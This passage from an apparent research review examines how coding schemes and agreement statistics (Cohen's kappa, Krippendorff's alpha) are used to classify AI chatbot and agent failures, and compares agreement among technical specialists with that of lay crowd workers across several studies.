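# Can non-specialists reliably classify AI failures? Coding schemes, recruitment and open participation in AI evaluation

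## What it means to code AI failures, and how agreement is measured

In social science, coding means sorting material into categories according to written rules. Researchers code the mistakes of AI systems so that they can count them, such as how often a chatbot invents a source, or whether a newer model does so less than the one before. Engineers or the researchers themselves usually do the sorting. Before evidence can show whether people without that training could do it as well, researchers need to define "as well".

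### From an answer to a label

Suppose a traveller pastes a hotel's cancellation policy into a chatbot. The policy allows free cancellation up to 48 hours before arrival. The traveller will arrive on Friday at 3 p.m. and asks for the latest time to cancel for free. The chatbot answers "Thursday at 3 p.m." The right answer is Wednesday at 3 p.m., and a traveller who trusted the chatbot could have to pay for the room.

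A coding scheme, or codebook, is a written set of categories, definitions, examples and decision rules for labelling material like this. A small scheme might have four categories: the answer contradicts the document, adds something the document does not contain, leaves out something the user needed, or has no failure. The person who applies the scheme is called a coder, or in many studies an annotator or rater. Here, the coder reads the policy, counts back 48 hours from Friday afternoon and records "contradicts the document". A researcher can then count this mistake along with others.

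Even this easy case needs a decision rule. If the scheme also had a category for arithmetic errors, one careful coder might choose it, guessing that the chatbot subtracted one day instead of two, while another chose contradiction. A rule such as "if a date or figure conflicts with the document, code contradiction, whatever produced the conflict" would prevent this disagreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends criteria that coders can observe, worked examples that include borderline cases, and an explicit statement of what to ignore, such as style.

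The scheme must also specify the unit of coding, the piece of material that gets a label. It can be a span of text, a response, a whole conversation or the log of everything an AI agent did. If the chatbot's reply had six sentences and only one was wrong, coding by response would give one failure out of one, and coding by sentence would give one out of six. A unit that is too coarse also makes labels hard to check. In a study of evaluative language, *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators labelled whole sentences, and the researchers struggled to assess the labels because they could not tell which words each annotator meant. They recommend having annotators mark the expression behind each label, which in the hotel case would be "Thursday at 3 p.m."

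One label can rest on three different judgements: detecting that something is wrong, naming the category of failure, and attributing the failure to a cause. Attribution is harder in the hotel example because the answer would read the same whether the model misread 48 as 24, subtracted badly, or used a search tool that fetched an old version of the policy that really did allow 24 hours. Anyone with the policy and a calendar can detect the failure, and anyone who has read the scheme has a fair chance of naming it, but attributing it requires the system's log and some ability to read it.

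Fine categories are harder to assign than coarse ones, even when coders don't have to judge what caused a failure. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorted chatbots' responses to users who disagreed with them. One layer of its coding scheme recorded what happened to the chatbot's original claim, with four possible outcomes. Where two human experts agreed, a large language model using the same codebook matched their label on 44.9% of cases with four outcomes, and on 85.2% once the researchers merged the four into "kept the claim" and "dropped it". A single agreement figure for "classifying failures" can therefore refer to quite different tasks, depending on how fine the categories are.

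### Who counts as a non-specialist

A coder may bring three kinds of knowledge. Technical knowledge comes from training in machine learning or software engineering. Domain knowledge comes from professional training in the subject the AI is working on, such as law, medicine or translation. Familiarity with the coding scheme comes from hours spent applying its categories, comparing results and learning how to tell one category from another.

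A non-specialist, or lay coder, has neither technical training nor professional training in the subject of the material. Someone with practice can still be a non-specialist. A technical specialist has technical training, while a domain specialist has professional training in the subject but no technical training. Studies define these groups differently, so the meaning of a result depends on the study's criteria.

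Whether someone is a domain specialist depends on the material they are judging. A nurse is a specialist when she judges an AI's advice on wound care, but a non-specialist when she judges its answer about a tenancy dispute. The distinction is also less clear within a profession. A ward nurse judging chemotherapy doses has clinical training, though perhaps not the kind that helps, so a study that counts her as a domain specialist ought to say what her training was.

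Programmers who judge legal advice are hard to classify for a different reason. Under the definition they are technical specialists, so a study that reported their results as those of lay people would mislead its readers. But they know no more than a shopkeeper about whether the advice is right. Their training might make them suspicious in the right places, for example when a chatbot confidently cites court cases. A careful test would group programmers separately from lawyers and lay coders.

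A lay person who has trained on the scheme for two hours is still a non-specialist. That training is part of the study's design, and another team can repeat it with other people far more easily than it could repeat a law degree. After a year of full-time annotation, the term "non-specialist" fits less well, which is a good reason for studies to report hours of practice as well as credentials. Other traits can matter too. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* lists as one problem in its own design that all its human annotators were non-native speakers of English, which a list of their degrees would not have shown.

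### Agreement, accuracy and validity

Inter-coder reliability is how much coders working independently agree on labels, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The methods come largely from content analysis, which social scientists use to code newspapers, speeches and broadcasts. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a text-coding program, Krippendorff distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse. Stability is how consistently one coder labels the same material on different days. Replicability is how consistently different coders label the same material when they work separately from the same instructions. Accuracy is how closely the labels match a trusted standard.

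Accuracy is the strongest of these as evidence, but measuring it requires a trusted standard, which Krippendorff argues rarely exists. If researchers already had correct labels for all their material, they would not need coders. In practice, they collect reference labels for a small sample, usually from specialists, and compare other coders' labels with them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports accuracy and agreement between people separately. One expert labelled 320 responses, and the researchers measured how well the language model's labels matched the expert's. To test whether people could apply the scheme consistently, a second expert labelled 100 of the same responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. The two experts agreed on 77.5%.

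Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI answers to legal questions cite a court case that does not exist. Two lay coders without access to a legal database flag the same five answers, where the case names look absurd, and pass the other 95. They get a perfect score on any coefficient of agreement, but they have missed 15 of the 20 fabrications. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of these methods for language research, note that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, an analysis of how experts rate research papers, adds that raters may misread the material in the same way. This is a serious possibility for lay coders, because people who lack the same knowledge will tend to fall for the same plausible answers.

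Comparing the lay coders' labels with a lawyer's would reveal the 15 missed fabrications, but it would not prove that the lawyer was right. A lawyer who searched a database with poor coverage of one country might flag real cases as invented, and lay coders who accepted those cases as real would appear less accurate than they were.

Labels must also be valid, meaning that they capture what the study is about. Suppose researchers want to know how often a chatbot misleads clients, but their only category is "citation error". A wrong page number and an invented case would then get the same label. Even if lay coders and lawyers applied that category identically, the count would be a poor measure of how often clients are misled. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) argues that labels from language models can match expert coding and still fail to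 capture the underlying construct, and the argument applies equally to labels from people. Validity also depends on reliability. If coders disagree widely, some of them are wrong or the scheme does not fit the material, and the count means little in either case.

### How kappa and alpha work

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of items on which two coders give the same label. But coders who never looked at the material would still agree on some items, and Artstein and Poesio calculate how many. Two coders who pick at random between two categories would agree on half the items on average, and with three categories they would agree on a third. If 95% of items belong in one category and each coder assigns it at that rate without reading anything, they would agree on 90.5%, so 90% agreement on such material is slightly below chance.

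Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The top of the fraction is how far the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The chance agreement for each category is the rate at which one coder used it multiplied by the rate at which the other did, and the total chance agreement is the sum of these products.

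In two imaginary sets of 100 AI answers, two coders mark every answer "failure" or "no failure" and agree on 80 answers in each set.

| | Failures common | Failures rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both coders say "failure" | 40 | 2 |
| Both coders say "no failure" | 40 | 78 |
| Only coder A says "failure" | 10 | 10 |
| Only coder B says "failure" | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.79 |
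| κ | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the first set, each coder flags 50 answers. By chance they would both flag 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the answers and both pass another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50 and κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the second set, each coder flags 12. Chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 for "failure" plus 0.88 × 0.88 for "no failure", or 0.7888, so κ = (0.80 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888), or about 0.05.

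Krippendorff's alpha (α) serves the same purpose as κ but is calculated from disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is the average difference between labels that different coders gave to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two labels drawn from a pool of all the labels for all the items. α is 0 if labels for the same item differ as much on average as labels drawn from the pool, and 1 if labels for the same item never differ. For the two sets in the table, α is 0.60 and 0.06, almost the same as κ.

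α has practical advantages when a study uses many coders. It works for any number of them, it tolerates missing labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give an example with five observers who judged how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Not everyone judged every article, so the data held 159 judgements out of a possible 200. Most disagreements were between neighbouring steps. With the scale treated as ordered, α was 0.76; with the steps treated as unrelated categories, it was 0.48. A scheme that grades failures as minor, moderate or severe raises the same issue, and a reader needs to know which version a study used.

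Hayes and Krippendorff also object to κ in principle. Its chance term depends on how often each coder uses each label, so some systematic disagreement is counted as chance, which raises κ. If all 20 disagreements in the table's first set ran one way, with coder A flagging 60 answers and coder B only 40, observed agreement would still be 80%, but κ would rise from 0.60 to 0.62 even though one coder was now stricter than the other. α would stay at 0.60 because it pools the two coders' labels. Artstein and Poesio agree that a pooled coefficient is the right choice for reliability, but note that the two kinds of coefficient seldom differ by much in practice. The difference needs watching when groups are compared, because lay coders who flag systematically more or fewer answers than specialists would produce this pattern.

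Agreement also depends on the category at least as much as on the coders. The two experts in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* had an overall κ of 0.58, but 0.91 on whether a response contained an explicit apology and 0.54 on what happened to the disputed claim. In Reinstein's data, which cover 95 expert evaluations of 49 research papers, α was 0.52 for overall quality and 0.03 for openness and replicability. Low agreement among lay coders therefore does not show that their lack of expertise was the problem, unless specialists agreed more when applying the same categories to the same material.

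### Why rare failures lower the figure

In the second set in the table, the coders agree on 80 answers out of 100, but κ is close to zero. Artstein and Poesio's survey gives a formula that explains this. When two coders flag equally often, κ is the rate at which B flags answers that A flagged, minus the rate at which B flags answers that A passed. In the first set, those rates are 80% and 20%, a difference of 60 points. In the second, B flags 2 of the 12 answers that A flagged (16.7%) and 10 of the 88 that A passed (11.4%), a difference of about 5 points, so knowing that A flagged an answer is almost no help in predicting whether B will.

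This happens often in real studies. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts independently reviewed labels that a language model had given to 25 records of AI systems doing research. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but κ was 0.067 because nearly all their judgments fell into the category "correct". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes skewed labels as common in safety evaluation, so it reports raw agreement alongside α and κ.

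Some researchers conclude that κ is unsuitable for such data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for validation sets that are skewed by design, citing the paradox of high agreement with low κ. It reports raw agreement, with Gwet's AC1 and the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in place of κ. The experts' review of AI research records also reported PABAK. With two categories, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it is 0.60 for both sets in the table.

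Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, and for coding failures their argument is the stronger one. Reliability means that coders can tell the categories apart. When one category covers nearly everything, coders can agree by ticking it every time, so the only real test is whether they agree on the rare one. In failure coding, the rare category is usually what the study is looking for. A measure that gives 0.60 both to coders who agree on 40 failures and to coders who agree on two does not capture the agreement that matters.

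In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three language models judged whether chatbots' medical answers advised the patient to seek lab tests or a specialist, which very few answers did. Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22% of answers, with a κ of 0.000. Olmo and Qwen agreed on 96.24%, with a κ of 0.375. Raw agreement was almost identical for the two pairs, but κ was higher for Olmo and Qwen because they had some overlap in the answers they flagged.

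A high κ is harder to reach, though still possible, when a category is rare. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models coded about 62,000 responses for a category that appeared in roughly 5% of them. They agreed on 97% of responses, with a κ of 0.60. The paper calls this κ deflated, but it can also be taken at face value, since the formula implies that when one model flagged a response, the other did so roughly six times in ten.

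The defenders of the substitutes are right that κ depends on a handful of items when a sample has hardly any failures. If coder B had flagged one more of the answers that coder A flagged in the second set, κ would have risen from 0.05 to 0.13. The solution is to code more failures. Krippendorff's guideline, as Artstein and Poesio report it, is that each category should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. The second set would produce between one and two on "failure", and at that rate of flagging, reaching five would take about 350 answers. Until then, the raw counts, laid out as in the table above, give a reader more information than any single coefficient.

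### Where the thresholds come from

The best-known scale for judging a value such as 0.60 comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They wanted consistent terms for discussing one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans graded the same patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. The neurologists gave the same grade to 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", but people who cite the scale rarely mention this.

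Content analysts are stricter. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested treating values above 0.80 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.80 as grounds for tentative conclusions only. Artstein and Poesio describe how these thresholds became the norm in computational linguistics after an influential 1996 article, even though Krippendorff had proposed the 0.67 threshold very cautiously. They also quote his later view that even 0.80 is "a pretty low standard".

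The first set in the table has a κ of 0.60, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and too low even for tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's cut-offs. Liu and colleagues, citing a medical statistics article, give 0.60 as one industry standard for strong agreement, and mention in a footnote that many texts recommend 0.80. The cut-offs also change as people repeat them. Reinstein describes values above 0.667 as often acceptable for high-stakes decisions, which is nearly the reverse of what Krippendorff proposed.

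Nobody derived any of these thresholds from the consequences of a wrong label, which vary. Noisy labels may be good enough to show that one chatbot invents sources five times as often as another, but not to decide which individual medical answers to withdraw. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a text for medical researchers, says that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. Beating chance is not a useful criterion either. Cohen himself called it trivial, because one expects far more of any measurement. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a study of how programmers instruct language models, sensibly uses the customary terms for levels of agreement only as description. It bases its judgement on the size of the scoring errors, whether they tend in one direction, and a reading of the disagreements.

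### A scheme that works in other hands

A high agreement coefficient means little if the coders are unsuitable, whatever threshold it meets. In Krippendorff's methodology, coded data, like experimental results, must be reproducible by others. Artstein and Poesio list three requirements for this. The coding scheme must be complete and usable, with step-by-step instructions. The study must state clear criteria for choosing coders, so that others can find similar ones. The coders must also work independently.

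Hayes and Krippendorff say that observers should be "common enough to be found elsewhere". In the ATLAS.ti guide, Krippendorff adds that coders should be freely replaceable, that researchers should be able to describe the coders' training so that others can repeat it, and that the coders' abilities should represent those of the people who will act on the data. He also says that agreement looks better than it is when researchers choose coders among close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result, train them thoroughly without documenting it, let them discuss how to read the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus.

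People who design a coding scheme for AI failures usually apply it themselves, which can inflate agreement. Two colleagues who spent months arguing over what counts as a "planning error" will agree on which failures are planning errors. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research so well, not because they are following the written instructions. The collaborators' κ then reflects both the instructions and the months of argument, but anyone else who uses the scheme has only the instructions.

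Coders can discuss their judgements before and after the independent coding used to measure agreement. Calibration, which is practice coding followed by discussion, is compatible with the methodology if the researchers document it and another team could repeat it. Adjudication, the settling of disagreements after independent coding, is a reasonable way to arrive at final labels, but agreement must be calculated before it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, two people using the study's five-level rubric agreed on 68% of judgements, with a κ of 0.54. The paper reports these pre-adjudication values because they reflect the rubric itself rather than a consensus reached through discussion.

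Artstein and Poesio doubt that all of Krippendorff's rules suit language research. The rules also do not favour lay coders as such. Researchers can describe and recruit again from a population of practising lawyers, or of adults who read English fluently, have no legal or technical training and have completed a fixed two-hour course. They cannot do this if the coders are described only as "the second author and a colleague from the same laboratory". The choice between lawyers and lay adults does matter for Krippendorff's condition about who will act on the data. If engineers will use the failure counts to repair a system, coders with engineers' abilities may satisfy that condition. If the counts are meant for patients, tenants or the general public, the scheme has to make sense to people like them.

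## How consistently specialists classify AI failures

A κ of 0.55 among lay coders of AI failures may be poor or as good as anyone achieves, depending on how consistently engineers and researchers code similar material. Published figures for this kind of coding range from about 0.3 to 0.88. The coders in those studies had different things to decide and different amounts of practice, so no single figure can serve as the specialist standard.

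Most of these studies concern AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The log of one run, called a trace or trajectory, can be very long, and the mistake that caused the failure may come well before the end.

### The figure of 0.88

The usual reference point is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It lists 14 failure modes, in three groups, for systems in which several agents work together. The agreement figure usually cited for it is a κ of 0.88, from three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces.

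They did this labelling as part of developing the taxonomy, to settle what the failure modes were and the boundaries between them. The 0.88 therefore measures agreement among people who helped build the scheme, and as the previous section explained, that agreement partly reflects what they had already worked out together.

Fifteen traces are also too few for the figure to show much about agreement on any particular one of the 14 modes. To meet Krippendorff's guideline of five chance agreements per category, two coders would each have to find every mode in about 58% of the traces, and probably few of the modes were that common.

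Agreement was lower in a much larger test of categories drawn from MAST. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, such as looking up information or changing data on a site. They condensed MAST into four categories, roughly: violating a constraint, repeating actions without making progress, carrying on despite an unresolved technical problem, and acting inconsistently with the agents' own plan. All the annotators had backgrounds in software engineering and had practised on examples with reference labels. Three of them coded every run independently. Their agreement on the main category of each failure was 0.62, measured by Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two coders.

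The two figures come from different traces, so the gap between them can't be attributed to a single cause. But 0.62 is the safer estimate of how consistently trained engineers classify failures, because it is based on about 35 times as many traces as 0.88 and the coders had fewer categories to confuse.

The same engineers also marked the earliest step in each run where the trace showed something fixable. They agreed more about this step than about what to call the failure. Fleiss' κ was 0.81 for the kind of step they chose, all three picked exactly the same step in 73.88% of runs, and at least two did in 95.90%.

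A fourth annotator then read the whole trace and the three sets of labels, and wrote the final labels. This annotator could overrule the other three. The final categories differed from the pooled categories of the first three annotators in 113 runs, or 21%. Some of that difference is expected, because the pool includes every category that even one annotator proposed. But the 0.62 measures agreement among the first three annotators, not the reliability of the fourth annotator's labels, which are the ones people who use the dataset get.

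### Before and after practice

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) reports agreement both early and late in the development of its classification scheme. The study covered 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 taken from GitHub. Each failure gets four labels: who or what was responsible (the agent, its surroundings or both), the stage of the work, the capability involved, and a specific type from a list of 65.

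The first label records what was responsible for the failure, which may not be clear from what the user sees, as with the hotel answer in the previous section. When an agent's request to an outside service fails, the agent is responsible if it made up a wrong value for the request, while its surroundings are responsible if the service was down. Responsibility may be mixed if the service returned garbled data and the agent never checked it.

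In a pilot, κ was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Li and colleagues put this down to ambiguous borderline cases and to inconsistent readings of the finer types, stages and capabilities. They revised the codebook, the templates for extracting evidence and the rules for borderline cases, and then froze the procedure. The main coder had two degrees in computer science and five years of professional software engineering. A second coder, with 14 years of experience in computer science, practised on separate records and then labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels. Their agreement was much higher than in the pilot:

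| Label | Options | κ on 150 GitHub failures | κ on 80 failures from papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of responsibility | 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the work | 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Specific type | 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The change in agreement between the two measurements cannot be attributed to practice alone, because the codebook also changed. The account of the pilot omits who the coders were, whether they were all people, and the number of records, so the 0.3 to 0.4 cannot serve as a specialist baseline. The pilot does show that agreement can be low before a scheme's designers revise it. To compare a lay group fairly with the later figures, researchers would have to give the group a revised codebook and a practice round too.

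On the failures from papers, the coders agreed more on the type than on the stage, even though there were 65 types and only five stages. This may be because a type names something the record describes, while the stage depends on where the defect first entered the process. Merging categories can raise agreement, as it did with the chatbot responses in the previous section, but a short list of abstract options may be harder to use than a long list of concrete ones.

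The coders also had help that a person reading a raw trace would lack. A language model had already split the GitHub discussions into steps containing one fault each, and people had checked the divisions. The discussions often included logs, programmers' comments and descriptions of the eventual fix, so they may already have contained part of the diagnosis. The second coder also reviewed 50 steps that contained no failure, but Li and colleagues report no agreement figure for them. Their κ values therefore measure agreement on how to name and attribute a failure that somebody has already found.

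### Finding the errors as well as naming them

Agreement was lower when coders had to search a whole attempt for anything that had gone wrong. In *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people read 42 failed attempts by AI systems at benchmark problems and decided which of 17 error codes applied to each. The codes had detailed definitions. To record "premature commitment", for example, an annotator had to point to both the decision to stop and the essential work left undone, not just an incorrect final answer.

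The pair agreed on 86.8% of 714 yes-or-no decisions, with a κ of 0.472 (95% interval 0.393 to 0.554). Most codes do not apply to most attempts, so much of the raw agreement comes from both people saying no. Zhou and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.548, which leaves out those shared noes. It means that when one person recorded an error, the other also recorded it about 55% of the time, on average. These figures imply that both people applied the same code to the same attempt about 57 times, and that one applied a code without the other about 94 times.

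The description of this test omits the annotators' training, so the result can only tentatively be included in a specialist baseline. If the annotators were experts, then experts reached agreement of only 0.47 with a careful codebook. If they were not, lay coders may be closer to the engineers than the lower figure suggests, because the annotators' task was harder than the one in the GitHub study.

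In another exercise, three people labelled what the AI system was doing in short passages of its work: understanding the task, planning, reasoning, using a tool, checking a result or committing to an answer. On 60 passages that they labelled without seeing a machine's suggestion, κ between pairs of people averaged 0.470. Agreement was no better than for the error codes, even though this task didn't involve finding errors. Zhou and colleagues used the exercise to calibrate their instructions, so it is closer to a pilot than to a final result.

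### When the reference labels are the odd ones out

A low score against reference labels can result from poor coding or poor labels, and a study of mathematical reasoning shows how hard it is to tell which. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure Compositional Collapse, his term for a failure in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. For instance, a model might identify that a rate changes halfway through, then calculate as if the rate were constant. Twelve models solved school-level word problems in eleven languages, and a fixed language model, Claude Sonnet 5, inspected and labelled their work. Compositional Collapse was the most common failure for all twelve models according to those labels.

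To check the inspector, Beesetty asked native speakers of the eleven languages, one per language, to review 179 answers. They saw the problem, the reference answer and the model's work, but not the inspector's verdict. He asked them in plain language whether the final answer was correct and, if it was wrong, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. He gave them a short definition and one example of this failure, but not the category's name.

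The native speakers agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.932). On the 142 answers they had judged wrong, they matched the inspector on Collapse 50.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% expected by chance (κ = 0.093). The inspector saw Collapse in 66.2% of these answers, and the native speakers saw it in 36.6%.

Beesetty then had a different native speaker of each language re-rate the 142 answers without seeing the first round's labels. The second round marked 21 answers as unclear. On the other 121, the two rounds agreed on 83.5%, with a κ of 0.659, while neither round's κ with the inspector exceeded 0.094. The agreement between rounds suggests that native speakers can recognise this kind of failure and that the category is not too vague to use, which the first two sets of labels alone could not show.

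The paper calls the rounds Human 1 and Human 2, but each is a panel with one reviewer per language. The reviewers were volunteers, apart from the author, who reviewed the Telugu answers in the first round. Beesetty chose them for their language and does not report any technical training. Some may have been engineers, but the design did not require it. They had a few lines of instruction and never conferred. The 0.659 is therefore not a specialist result, although it comes from the same paper as a failure taxonomy and is about as high as the engineers' figures above.

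The true level of agreement is uncertain. Both panels saw the same example and may have shared a narrow reading of it. Counting every "unclear" as a yes lowers κ to 0.467, while counting every one as a no barely changes it. The answers also came from only eight problem structures, and the panels judged one category rather than 14 or 65.

The inspector had worked from different instructions than the human reviewers. Its definition included parts of the problem that the model had "invented" as well as those it had noticed. It had to look for every failure mode in every answer, was explicitly told to judge against the reference answer, and had no example. Beesetty then gave the inspector's model the human reviewers' instructions word for word. On the 106 answers to which it and both panels gave a definite label, its κ with the second panel rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so most of the gap had come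 from the wording of the task.

Some of the inspector's labels were also verifiably wrong. In two problems, a character's dogs each have 13 puppies with spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. The translated text supports an answer of 11%, but the reference answer was still 89%, so models that correctly solved the translated problem were marked wrong. The inspector labelled 27 of 32 such answers Collapse, while the two panels gave that label to 4 and 8 of them. One reviewer wrote, without being asked, that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the text did not mention spots.

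The inspector was a language model, so these results do not directly test a human expert's labels. However, the same problem arises with any single labeller. If the inspector's labels had been the standard, two panels that largely agreed with each other would both have failed. When one expert and one lay coder disagree, it is impossible to tell from that alone which of them is the outlier. An expert who wrote the scheme may also, like the inspector, be applying a wider definition than the one on the coder's sheet.

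The results in *AlphaDiana* show the same problem with human references. A language model's error labels agreed with one annotator's on 84.5% of decisions and with a second annotator's on 91.5%. Its F1 score was 0.743 against the second annotator and about 0.47 against the first, as implied by the reported average of 0.608. A lay coder who gave the same labels would look mediocre or fairly good depending on which annotator set the standard.

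Comparing two experts' labels can show that they disagree, and adding more experts helps identify whose labels differ from the rest. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which examines how groups of language-model agents fail to coordinate, reports κ for each of the six pairs among four expert annotators and for all four together. The pairwise values would show if one expert disagreed with the other three, which a single overall κ can hide.

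### What a single coefficient can conceal

A perfect score on a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks. Two coders who agree 86% of the time in the long run will still agree on all of 20 incidents about one time in 20, giving a κ of 1.00. Even with 121 answers, the 95% interval of 0.514 to 0.785 around the native speakers' 0.659 includes nearly every figure in the GitHub study.

Measured agreement can depend as much on which items are coded first as on how many are coded. When reviews in six of the eleven languages had come back, Beesetty found a κ of 0.280 between reviewers and inspector, and the two used the Collapse label at almost the same rate, 58.6% and 62.1%. Those happened to be languages in which the models performed best. With the rest of the sample included, κ fell to 0.093, and the inspector was using the label nearly twice as often as the reviewers. A study that tests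 lay coders on clear, well-written failures could overestimate agreement in the same way.

Some studies use a language model as the second coder, but its agreement with a person is a poor substitute for agreement between people. In the GitHub study, a language model reviewed all the data, and its κ with the human labels for failure type was 0.81. The second human coder reached 0.65 on a sample of the same material. For the failures from papers, both figures were 0.72. Li and colleagues label the model's figures as human–LLM agreement, but a reader who took 0.81 as the specialist standard would expect far too much of lay coders. Agreement with a model can also make a category look worse than it is. The inspector's agreement with each panel on Collapse was only 0.09, yet people could apply that category.

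Rules about how many labels a failure may have can also create disagreement or hide it. In Beesetty's data, 50.1% of failures carried evidence for more than one category, and his classifier kept whichever it tested first. Changing the order of the tests moved Collapse's share of all failures between 26.4% and 76.4%. When human coders must pick one category, two engineers may both see that an agent ignored a constraint and then repeated itself, but disagree about which failure was the main one. This may explain part of the gap between 0.62 and perfect agreement in *Repair or Resample?*, since its coders could assign several categories but had to name one as primary.

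### What a lay group would have to match

The figures below all measure agreement between people. They come from different material and use slightly different coefficients, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Task | κ | Coders and preparation | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide what was responsible for an isolated failure | 0.71–0.79 | Two technical specialists, after calibration | Li and colleagues |
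| Name its type from 65 | 0.65–0.72 | Same | Li and colleagues |
| Place it by stage or capability | 0.61–0.69 | Same | Li and colleagues |
| Identify the kind of step where a run went wrong | 0.81 | Three technical specialists, after calibration | Luan and colleagues |
| Choose the main category from four for a whole run | 0.62 | Same | Luan and colleagues |
| Find every error in a whole attempt, from 17 codes | 0.47 | Two people, training not given | Zhou and colleagues |

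To match technical specialists, a trained lay group would need to reach agreement of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 when classifying failures that somebody has already found and extracted. It would need about 0.6 when choosing a main category after reading a whole run, and the figure may be as low as 0.5 for finding every error in an attempt. People and language models agreed at 0.85 or above when checking a final answer against a known correct one, so a much lower score from a lay group on that task would be a real problem.

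The lay coders with a κ of 0.55 would agree somewhat less than specialists who classified isolated failures, but at least as well as the two annotators who searched whole attempts. Few of the specialists' figures reach the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends, and several fall below his lower threshold of 0.67. A study that rejected lay coders for scoring below 0.80 would have to reject most of the engineers by the same rule.

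## What happened when people without technical training were tested

No published study appears to have given lay coders a taxonomy of chatbot or agent failures and measured how well they applied it. The closest tests instead used machine-written news, translations, images, and messages of support between strangers. Most of them omit useful information, such as whether the lay coders agreed with one another or how their labels compared with a specialist's.

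### Ten kinds of error in machine-written news

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) built Scarecrow, a coding scheme for crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). It has ten categories for problems in a paragraph of news. The researchers started from linguistic analysis and from errors that language models had made, then revised the categories over several pilot rounds, in which 30 crowd workers produced 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs.

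Five of the categories cover language errors, such as repetition, self-contradiction and straying from the opening sentence. Three cover factual errors: bad maths, breaches of common sense, and "encyclopedic" errors such as calling Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan. The other two, "needs Google" and "technical jargon", are for passages a reader cannot judge without help. Workers were told not to look up passages they marked "needs Google", so Scarecrow tests what people notice while reading, not how well they check facts.

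Dou and colleagues wanted categories that everyday people could use after one or two hours of training. Each worker received $40 to take a qualification that was both a course and an exam. It had ten exercises in marking a given kind of error (5 points each), ten multiple-choice questions (3 points each), and a full paragraph with seven errors (20 points for finding any five). The pass mark was 90 out of 100.

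Workers who passed read an opening sentence by a human writer and a paragraph that continued it. The paragraph came from one of four language models or from the original article, and the workers did not know which. For each problem they found, they highlighted the smallest stretch of text that contained it, chose one category, rated its severity and explained their reasoning. Ten workers annotated each of the 1,300 paragraphs, producing about 13,000 annotations and more than 41,000 highlighted spans.

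The reported α doesn't show that these crowd workers agreed more than most of the engineers in the previous section, even though it is above 0.6 for every category and above 0.8 for most. For encyclopedic errors α was 0.98, but when at least one of the ten workers marked a word as an encyclopedic error, a second worker did so only 12% of the time. With so little overlap in a rare category, α should be close to zero, as κ was when two coders rarely flagged the same answers.

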